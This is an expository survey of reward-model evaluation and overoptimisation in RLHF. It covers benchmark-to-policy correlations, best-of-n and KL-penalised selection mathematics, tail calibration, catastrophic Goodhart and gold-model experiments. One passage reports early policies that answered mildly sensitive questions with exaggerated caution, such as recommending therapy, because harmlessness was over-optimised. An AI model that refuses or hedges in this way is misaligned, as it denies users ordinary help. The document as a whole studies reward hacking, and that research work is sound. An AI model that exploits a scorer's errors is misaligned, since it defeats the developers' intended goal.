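| Tulu start, prompts similar to those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu start, flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Tulu start, other training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama Instruct start | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

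Among the nine matched reward models, benchmark scores varied by 19 points and the PPO results by only 1.2. The highest PPO result came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark. Low benchmark scores helped rule out very bad reward models, but scores above about 50 didn't help to choose between the remaining models.

Of the 17 reward models, the Llama-based ones had the highest benchmark and best-of-16 scores, but they hardly improved the policy in PPO. Two of the reward models had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes, but started from different models. The one that started from Llama Instruct scored higher on the benchmark than the one that started from Tulu (72.9 against 67.9), but the policy trained with it averaged lower after PPO (54.5 against 60.4).

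Llama Instruct and Tulu were both built from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in the training that followed. The study had no reward model from an entirely different family, because a different tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens) complicates PPO. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the KL penalty to $\beta = 0.0325$, but they don't establish its cause. They found that reward models tend to favour text from the language model they started from. That could be connected to the gap, but it doesn't explain why selection from Tulu's own answers worked so well.

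The link between benchmark scores and PPO results is weaker than the overall correlation suggests. Across the 17 published results, the correlation is 0.72, but without the three reward models trained on flipped preferences it is −0.72, mainly because of the Llama-based models. For the remaining 14 models, benchmark scores and best-of-16 results have a correlation of 0.66. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers using PPO should apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model.

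Rank accuracy also doesn't measure properties that matter in training, such as how widely a reward model's scores vary among responses to the same prompt. It counts every error as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* disputes this, arguing that different errors affect training in different ways.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. It compares its ranking of reward models with their rankings when used for best-of-n and PPO. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, which is low, though higher than for two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences. The reported values fit a comparison of just six reward models, in which case a random ordering would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

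### Policies rated by people

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 chatbots. The second contains 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, science and coding. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from one language model. The researchers left out prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong, and most of those with less than 10% or more than 90% correct.

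For the training experiment, Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high scores on the first RewardBench. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then built a separate set of preference pairs from each reward model's scores. In each pair, the chosen response was the highest-scoring one, and the rejected response came from a randomly drawn rank. They trained a copy of the Llama model on each set with DPO. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine new policies and three unaltered models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

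The resulting ratings ran from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of error of about ten points. A gap of 44 points means people would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time. The model before training was rated 1178. Five of the nine policies were above that and four were slightly below, within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

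The researchers compared these ratings with many measurements of the reward models on fixed data. Accuracy on individual human votes predicted the ratings best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on the checkable answers predicted them less well, and mathematics was the most useful of the five tests. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. This may be partly due to how the researchers selected the nine models, which had all done well on that benchmark and differed little in their scores.

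How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots had almost no correlation with the ratings. To produce such a ranking, a tester uses the reward model to pick the winner of every comparison and counts each chatbot's wins. Errors on individual answers can cancel out in these totals. The reward model Athene-RM-70B agreed with only 66.6% of the individual votes, yet its ranking of the 20 chatbots had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. Policy training uses scores for individual responses, so Frick and colleagues think measuring at that level is more informative.

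They also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did. They standardised the accuracies for categories such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, and took a value near the bottom of each reward model's results. This raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80. They explain the increase by suggesting that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. This is plausible, but the increase is far too small to confirm it with nine reward models.

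The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 across nine cases runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers compared dozens of combinations of measurement and category, so some would have shown high correlations by chance. Chatbot Arena users supplied both the benchmark votes and the final ratings, so a shared taste for a certain style could raise the correlation. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations for human votes fell slightly, but those for checkable answers did not.

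### One scorer under increasing pressure

All these correlations compare different scorers under the same amount of optimisation, whereas overoptimisation concerns a single scorer as optimisation increases. The table shows three invented scorers that select answers from the same policy.

| Scorer | Benchmark score | True reward, $n=1$ | True reward, $n=16$ | True reward, $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
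| P | 60 | 50 | 55 | 30 |
| Q | 70 | 50 | 60 | 35 |
| R | 80 | 50 | 65 | 40 |

The correlation between benchmark score and true reward is 1 with both $n = 16$ and $n = 10{,}000$ candidates. But at $n = 10{,}000$, even the best scorer selects worse answers than the policy would give without selection.

The training studies were also poorly suited to finding a decline of this kind. In the DPO experiment, each reward model scored 16 responses per prompt once, before training began, and did not score the new policy's responses. In PPO, the reward model scores new responses throughout training, but Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate version from each set of runs, so their table would show only the peak if the true reward rose and then fell.

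Frick and colleagues used the checkable half of PPE to measure individual reward models under increasing optimisation pressure. For every $K$ from 1 to 32, they calculated how often a reward model's top choice among $K$ responses was correct. On the coding test, many reward models' accuracy peaked and then fell, even in this small range. Peak accuracy and accuracy at $K = 32$ were not among the best predictors of the DPO ratings. Frick and colleagues suggest these measurements may be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation. Others have since reused the dataset to look for failures among the top scores.

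Rare errors are especially hard to find with a benchmark. Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad but scores higher than any good response. Outside the Ties domain, RewardBench 2 has 1,763 prompts and 5,289 incorrect responses. If these were typical of what the policy writes, there would be a 59% chance that the benchmark contained no such response. One such response would lower the overall score by at most 0.1 points. Best-of-16 would return such a response for about one prompt in 600, and best-of-10,000 for 63% of prompts.

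## Mathematics of optimisation: when a ranking fails at the top

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so applying any strictly increasing function to them, even a different one for each prompt, leaves the same response on top. In KL-penalised reinforcement learning, the optimal policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score, so the same function can move probability from one response to another.

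Some selection methods also depend on the size of the scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses one of them, soft best-of-n. This method samples $n$ responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the response's score. With $\lambda = 1$, it returns D, the wrong answer to the egg question, 45% of the time. Doubling the scores raises this to 60%. As $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

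### How far best-of-n moves the policy

A response's quantile $u$ is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. If no two responses have the same score, a single sample's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ independent samples has a quantile below $u$ only if all $n$ samples do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the probability density of the best sample's quantile, $n u^{n-1}$.

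Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a response at quantile $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses. The average of $\log u$ for the winner is $-1/n$, so

$$\text{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 for $n = 4$, 3.17 for $n = 64$ and 4.55 for $n = 256$. Researchers have often used it to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning at equal divergence.

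However, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. They assume that the policy has finitely many possible responses and that each has a different score. In their counterexample, the policy gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the scorer rates one higher. Best-of-4 returns the worse answer one time in 16, so the true divergence is 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64. With more samples, the true divergence approaches $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, but the formula's value keeps growing.

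The formula is accurate when the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $n = 100$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, this bound is about 0.00002. Long answers usually meet this condition, but yes-or-no answers don't, so the formula can greatly overestimate how far selection has moved the policy on yes-or-no questions.

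### The quantile identity

Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at score quantile $u$. Since the winner's quantile has density $n u^{n-1}$, the expected true reward of best-of-n is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

Khalaf and colleagues use the same change from scores to quantiles, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds on it. The identity requires independent samples from one policy, a bounded $Q$ and no tied scores, but not any particular distribution of the scorer's errors. It also holds for an average over prompts if $Q$ is averaged the same way.

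The weight $n u^{n-1}$ shifts quickly towards the top scores as $n$ grows. At $n = 64$, the winner comes from the top-scoring 1% of the policy's responses with probability $1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47$.

Suppose a scorer is perfect except at the very top. The true reward equals $u$ for every response up to $u = 0.99$ and is zero above that. Two random responses both fall below 0.99 in 98.01% of pairs, and the scorer orders all these pairs correctly. It gets a pair wrong when exactly one response is in the top 1%. Its rank accuracy is therefore about 98%. The identity gives

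$$V(n) = \int_0^{0.99} u \cdot n u^{n-1}\, du = \frac{n}{n+1}\, 0.99^{\,n+1}$$

| $n$ | KL divergence | Average score quantile | Winners from the top 1% | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.800 | 4% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.909 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 | 47% | 0.51 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.996 | 92% | 0.08 |

The true reward peaks at 0.81, with exactly the same value at $n = 9$ and $n = 10$. From $n = 69$ onwards, selection does worse than returning a single random response.

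Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more sample. A new sample changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. The probability that the winner moves from below quantile $u$ to above it is $u^n(1-u)$, which is largest at $u = n/(n+1)$. Adding up the resulting changes in $Q$ gives

$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

In the example, a tenth sample adds 0.0090 by moving the winner higher within the correct part of the ranking and loses 0.0090 by sometimes moving it past 0.99, so $n = 9$ and $n = 10$ tie.

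Where an error falls in the ranking matters as much as its size. Suppose the same scorer were right about the top 1% of responses but misjudged the bottom 1%, which had a true reward of 1. Its rank accuracy would still be about 98%, and best-of-256 would still have a divergence of 4.55, but the expected true reward would be 0.996 instead of 0.08. This difference at equal divergence illustrates Wahi's (2026) argument in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that distance from the reference policy can't by itself rank optimisation methods by how vulnerable they are.

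For a small pool of responses, testers use a version of the identity that averages over every possible subset of a given size. In the egg example, B and C are good and A and D are bad. A random answer is good half the time. The higher-scoring of two answers is also good half the time, in three of the six possible pairs. The highest-scoring of three is good only in the set without D, one of four possible sets, so the rate falls to 25%. With all four answers, D scores highest and the rate is zero.

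### The same ranking in KL-penalised training

If the scores in the constructed example are the quantiles themselves, reinforcement learning gives much the same result as best-of-n. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 1.30 and an expected true reward of 0.81, close to the figures for best-of-10. Khalaf and colleagues show that the two methods are similar whenever scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If $n$ is one plus a Poisson random number, best-of-n needs at most 0.007 more KL divergence than the optimal policy to reach the same average score.

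Adding 1 to every score in the top 1% doesn't change the order, so best-of-10 still has an expected true reward of 0.81. But in the optimal policy for $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a top-1% response rise by a factor of $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. The policy now produces such responses 99.96% of the time, up from 9.5%, and its expected true reward falls to 0.0004. Compressing the scores at the top would instead lower those odds and protect the policy from the error. A developer can't tell from the ranking alone whether the top scores are stretched or compressed.

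### How often the true reward can turn

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that any bounded, non-negative true reward follows one of four patterns as optimisation increases under best-of-n or KL-penalised training. The true reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling.

That claim is too strong. Suppose the scorer in the example is wrong only between the quantiles 0.99 and 0.9999, and responses above 0.9999 have a true reward of 1. The expected true reward then rises to 0.81 at $n = 10$, falls to 0.06 at $n = 500$ and rises again to 0.63 at $n = 10{,}000$.

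Gui and colleagues prove that, for scores without ties, the curve of $V(n)$ has at most as many turning points as the curve of $Q(u)$. Selection can smooth out a dip in $Q$ but can't create one, so if $V(n)$ declines, the average true reward must fall somewhere as scores rise. If $Q$ has a single peak, $V(n)$ has at most one, and a developer can stop at the first $n$ where another sample no longer helps. If $Q$ has several turning points, stopping there may miss a later rise.

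### Tail calibration

These results suggest testing a scorer directly on its highest-scoring responses. For the responses above quantile $\tau$, Gui and colleagues define the tail excess as their average true reward minus the overall average $\mu$:

$$\mathcal{T}_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau} \int_\tau^1 \big(Q(u) - \mu\big)\, du$$

A negative value means that the highest-scoring responses are worse than a random sample. Strictly increasing changes to the scores don't affect this value, whereas the expected calibration error depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Calculating the value requires the true reward, so testers need checked answers or another independent measure of quality.

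The choice of $\tau$ can change the sign of the tail excess. In the constructed example, the tail excess is −0.49 for the top 1% of responses, almost zero for the top 2% and +0.29 for the top 5%. A tester who looked only at the top 5% would conclude that high scores indicate good responses, although best-of-256 nearly always returns a worthless one. As a rough guide, best-of-$n$ depends mainly on the top $1/n$ of responses, so a test for $n = 100$ should look at about the top 1%.

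This also limits what a finite test can establish. If two scorers have the same $Q$ below quantile $1-\delta$, their expected true rewards differ by at most

$$\text{(range of true reward)} \times \big(1 - (1-\delta)^n\big)$$

An error in the top 1/100,000 of responses can change the result by at most 0.26% of the range at $n = 256$, but by up to 63% at $n = 100{,}000$. A curve that rises all the way to $n = 256$ can therefore still fall later. Gui and colleagues have used the tail excess to audit real reward models, and they advise against extrapolating beyond the number of responses in the pool.

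### Light and heavy tails in the errors

The constructed scorer fails because its errors all occur at the top. Random errors can also concentrate there, because selecting for a high score also selects for a large positive error. Gui and colleagues analyse this effect by writing the score as the true reward plus an error, assuming that the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it.

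Suppose half of the responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. A response scoring 5 is either a good one with an error of 4 or a bad one with an error of 5. The more likely case depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error grows. If the errors have density $p$, the odds that a response with score $s$ is good are $p(s-1)/p(s)$.

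The table compares three distributions of error. The Gaussian is the bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, with a density that here falls by a factor of $e$ for each unit of error. Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavy tails, so very large errors are much more common than under the other two.

| Score | Chance of a good response, Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student's $t$ errors |
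|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

Under Gaussian errors, each extra unit of error reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the one before, so an extreme score is strong evidence of a good response. Under Laplace errors, each extra unit reduces the likelihood by the same factor, and scores above 1 give no further information. Under Student's $t$, an error of 20 is almost as likely as an error of 19. A score of 20 is therefore little evidence of a good response, and the probability that the response is good returns towards the overall average of 50%.

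The general theorem uses the slope of $-\log p(t)$, which measures how fast the density is falling in relative terms. If this slope approaches a limit $\lambda_*$ for large errors, the average true reward at the very top of the ranking approaches

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\, e^{\lambda_* R}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda_* R}\big]}$$

where $R$ is the true reward of a response from the reference policy. For Gaussian errors, $\lambda_*$ is infinite and the limit is the best possible true reward. For Laplace errors it is finite, which gives a plateau above the average. For heavy-tailed errors it is zero, and the limit is the plain average. In that case, if best-of-n beats a random response at any $n$, there must be a finite $n$ that works best.

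Improvement under Gaussian errors never stops, but it is slow. The largest of 100 Gaussian errors is about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and the largest of 10,000 is only about 3.9. Under heavy-tailed errors, improvement can stop at a small $n$. For equal numbers of good and bad responses, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best $n$ is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the scale of the errors barely changed these figures.

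Simulations also tested up to 512 samples per prompt, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.95 between score and true reward. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, the true reward declined at every correlation tested. With thirty, it kept rising throughout, even though by the theorem it must eventually fall. A high correlation between score and quality therefore doesn't rule out a decline, and a heavy tail may not cause one at any $n$ that developers would use.

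Rare errors can undo the gains from optimisation. If a scorer's errors are usually Gaussian but heavy-tailed on a small fraction of responses, those responses come to dominate the highest scores as optimisation continues, and the true reward falls back to the average. Making the fraction smaller delays this but does not prevent it.

### When bad responses get noisier scores

The reassuring result for Gaussian errors depends on the error being independent of quality, but real scorers may be more erratic on some kinds of response than on others. Suppose half of the responses are good, with scores centred on 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the rest are bad, with scores centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The scorer puts 91% of good-bad pairs in the right order.

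| Score | Chance that the response is good |
|---|---|
| 4 | 90% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 7 | 23% |
| 8 | 2% |

A score of 8 is five standard deviations above the average for good responses but only four above the average for bad ones. At the top, the wider spread of the bad responses matters more than their lower average. Only about one response in 7,600 scores above 7, so best-of-16 would rarely be affected. A search through many thousands of responses, however, would mostly return bad ones.

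Gui and colleagues prove a general result for Gaussian errors whose standard deviation varies continuously with true reward. If the standard deviation is largest at a single level of true reward, the true reward of the response chosen by best-of-n approaches that level as $n$ grows. For large $n$, best-of-n therefore does worse than a random choice if the worst responses have the noisiest scores, but the noise is harmless if the best responses have them. Rank accuracy was 83% in one of the simulations where best-of-n failed.

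A ranking can fail at the top even when its scores are unbiased. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality. True reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 are scored with normally distributed error of standard deviation 2, and all others are scored exactly. Almost every extremely high score then belongs to a mediocre response with a large error, because responses that deserve such a score are much rarer.

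They say that the average true reward among responses scoring above a threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because responses with a true reward near 1 need a slightly smaller error than other mediocre responses to reach the same score. Their main point still holds, because the average can't exceed 1 in this example, whereas it would rise without limit if the errors were independent and Gaussian.

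### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues mainly study training with a KL penalty. They show that a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed. They call the resulting failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

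Their construction takes a high score threshold $t$ and raises the probability of responses above it to $c/t$, without changing the relative probabilities on either side. These responses score more than $t$, so the average score rises by about $c$ or more. If the reference policy exceeds the threshold with probability $\bar F(t)$, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

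The table takes $c = 10$ and compares a heavy tail, $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$, with an exponential one, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | Responses above it in the new policy | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains at least 10 points on average for almost no divergence, and the same method works for any $c$. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum, however large $\beta$ is. The formula for the exact solution to KL-penalised training also fails, because the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy is infinite, so the weights can't be turned into probabilities.

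The higher score comes with almost no increase in average true reward. The new policy differs from the reference policy in only a tiny fraction of its responses, and if the true reward has light tails, its average can't change much when the KL divergence is close to zero. This part of the argument assumes that the score has a finite average under the reference policy and depends only on the finished text, but it doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality.

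Light-tailed, independent errors are much less harmful. If the score is the true reward $V$ plus an error $X$, each response gets the weight

$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}$$

When $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $V$. The policy then gets the same true reward as if it had trained on $V$ directly, although it moves further from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if $V$ has no upper limit, its average grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero.

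They state this for all light-tailed errors, but the argument requires $e^{X/\beta}$ to have a finite average for every $\beta$. Gaussian errors meet this condition, but Laplace errors whose density falls by a factor of $e$ per unit meet it only for $\beta$ above 1. In the example with equal numbers of good and bad responses, lowering $\beta$ towards 1 raises the share of good responses to 73%, the same plateau as in best-of-n. For $\beta$ below 1, the objective has no maximum.

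Catastrophic Goodhart shows that certain policies exist, but reinforcement learning may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow during training, which could still improve the true reward. A model with a limited response length can write only finitely many texts, so their scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but they can still resemble a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters.

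To test whether reward model scores have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses generated with Llama 7B-chat. The scores were close to normally distributed, with no sign of heavy tails. An automated search for high-scoring text found a sequence that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But Llama was so unlikely to write this sequence that producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and the KL divergence from the original model by 13.35. It was less clear whether scores on random strings of tokens were heavy-tailed.

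This is some evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in the reward models of 2024, but a sampled set of scores can't rule out rare extreme errors. Light tails also don't rule out ordinary overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues note that earlier experiments found overoptimisation in reward models, and suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality.

Developers can prevent catastrophic Goodhart by bounding the reward, for example by passing the scores through the logistic function. A tiny fraction of responses then can't produce a huge average reward. The logistic function doesn't change the result of best-of-n, because it preserves the order of the scores. Bounding the reward can also misrepresent the goal when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would ignore very large gains and losses if developers capped its reward.

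### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Another limit comes from the amount of training data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how much true reward any policy can gain from $M$ comparisons if its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $K$. Their model makes the following assumptions:

- The true reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
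- Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability $p$.
- The reference policy chooses among the possible answers without any information about their rewards.
- Developers choose which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the future prompt.

Under these conditions, the gain in average true reward over the reference policy, $\Delta$, satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

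The proof bounds the gain separately by $K$ and by $M$. For the divergence, it uses a standard inequality. For any quantity $f$, the average of $f$ under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the reference policy. Let $f$ be $t$ times the amount by which a response's true reward exceeds the mean, for some positive $t$. Because the reference policy chooses blindly, the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

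$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For best-of-64, $K$ is at most 3.17, so the gain is at most $2.5\sigma$. Selecting with a perfect scorer would gain about $2.3\sigma$, so the bound is fairly tight.

For the data, the proof counts the responses that the comparisons provide information about. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of them are possible answers to the prompt. A response that was not compared has an expected reward equal to the mean, so choosing it brings no expected gain. The policy's expected gain is therefore at most the expected value of $Z$, where $Z$ is the largest amount by which the reward of a compared response that fits the prompt exceeds the mean, or zero if none exceeds it.

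The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, which gives

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le 1 + 2pM\, e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1 + 2pM)\, e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and choosing the best $t$ as before gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The same argument applies whether labellers always choose the better response or make random errors according to the Bradley-Terry model.

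The data limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every response fits every prompt, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most $3.9\sigma$, and a million allow $5.4\sigma$. If only 1% of responses fit a given prompt, the limit for 1,000 comparisons is $2.5\sigma$. The divergence limit reaches that same value at a divergence of about 3.0, which corresponds to best-of-56. Beyond that, a larger divergence budget doesn't raise the maximum gain unless developers also collect more comparisons.

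Aouad and colleagues show that a suitable choice of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order. With 1,000 comparisons, developers can rank 44 responses completely by comparing every pair. Choosing the best gains about $2.2\sigma$ if all 44 fit the prompt. A knockout tournament could find the best of 1,001 responses with the same number of comparisons, gaining about $3.2\sigma$, but the assumptions rule it out because its later rounds depend on earlier results.

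Independence of rewards is the least realistic assumption. Under it, comparing two responses gives no information about a third, whereas a real reward model learns from similarities between texts. The parameter $p$ only partly allows for this, since it lets one comparison help with several prompts but not with new responses. The limit might therefore be too strict for real reward models, although Aouad and colleagues found a similar rate of growth in tests with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters.

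The theorem also doesn't imply that true reward will fall. In the construction that achieves the gain, the scorer gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. The average score of any policy then equals its expected true reward, so a larger divergence budget can't lower the optimal policy's expected true reward. More optimisation can do harm only if the scores overstate the expected true reward of the responses it makes more likely. This can happen when there are too few comparisons and the scores don't account for the resulting uncertainty, or when the scores have a systematic error that more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't correct.

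## Controlled experiments scored by a separate judge

Mathematics shows that an accurate scorer can fail at the top of its ranking. To test whether the reward models that developers train do fail there, researchers optimise against one scorer and rate the results with a separate judge that is not used in the optimisation. They increase the optimisation strength and plot the judge's ratings against the KL divergence from the reference policy. Overoptimisation has occurred when the judge's ratings fall while the scorer's keep rising.

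The judge can be a group of people, a second reward model trained on different data, or a gold reward model. People come closest to the true reward, but tracing a curve takes many judgements because the differences between neighbouring points are small.

### People as judges

Stiennon and colleagues used human labellers as the judge. They trained several policies, each with a different KL penalty weight, against an early version of their summary scorer, and asked the labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, the labellers' preferences fell further below what the scorer predicted, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. One policy had a KL divergence of 250, far more than best-of-n can reach, since even 60,000 samples give only about 10.

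They also compared their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. When they used best-of-n to optimise each measure, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs written by the policies trained only on examples, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs written by a better policy trained on human feedback.

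The reward models undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it, a flaw that optimisation could exploit. When labellers made such edits, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The trained policies did write longer summaries, and adjusting for length reduced people's preference for these summaries over the human-written ones by about 5 percentage points.

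### Two scorers trained on separate halves of the data

For a cheaper test, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a set of scorers on each half. They trained policies against a scorer from the first half and rated the responses with scorers from the second to detect overfitting, as a test set does in ordinary machine learning. The policies and scorers came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

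The two scorers agreed closely early in training. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the first scorer gave the policy higher average ratings than the second did. Larger scorers were more robust, and policies trained against small scorers eventually received poor ratings from a 52-billion-parameter scorer.

Over much of training, the score rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is because a small policy change of size $\epsilon$ changes the average score in proportion to $\epsilon$, while the KL divergence, which starts at its minimum of zero, grows in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. Later experiments used $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as their measure of distance.

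The test detects errors that come from one half of the data, but not errors common to both halves. If crowdworkers like confident answers, both scorers will learn to reward confidence, and the second will give higher scores as training against the first makes the policy sound more confident. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two scorers may fail together. They also had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy from different points in training. The policy improved considerably, but not by the amounts that the scores predicted.

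They found one failure by reading the responses. Early in the project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed slight displeasure. A later analysis of early policies showed that scores on harmlessness prompts had reached the upper end of the range in the training data, while scores on helpfulness prompts were still well inside it. The same training run had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, which an average over all prompts would hide.

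### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, taken from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained scorers of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each scorer, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They used no KL penalty except in one set of runs.

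The gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so any decline had to come from the scorer's failure to match the gold model. The researchers shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

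where $R$ is the gain in gold score and the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for each method and scorer. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the position and height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
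| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-10 gains 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.00 with $n = 147$, then falls to 0.95 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 0.66 at $n = 60{,}000$. It would reach zero at about 24 million samples. The decline in best-of-n is slow because $d$ grows slowly with $n$.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Their reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, which can't be right. They tried forms without this defect, but these either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

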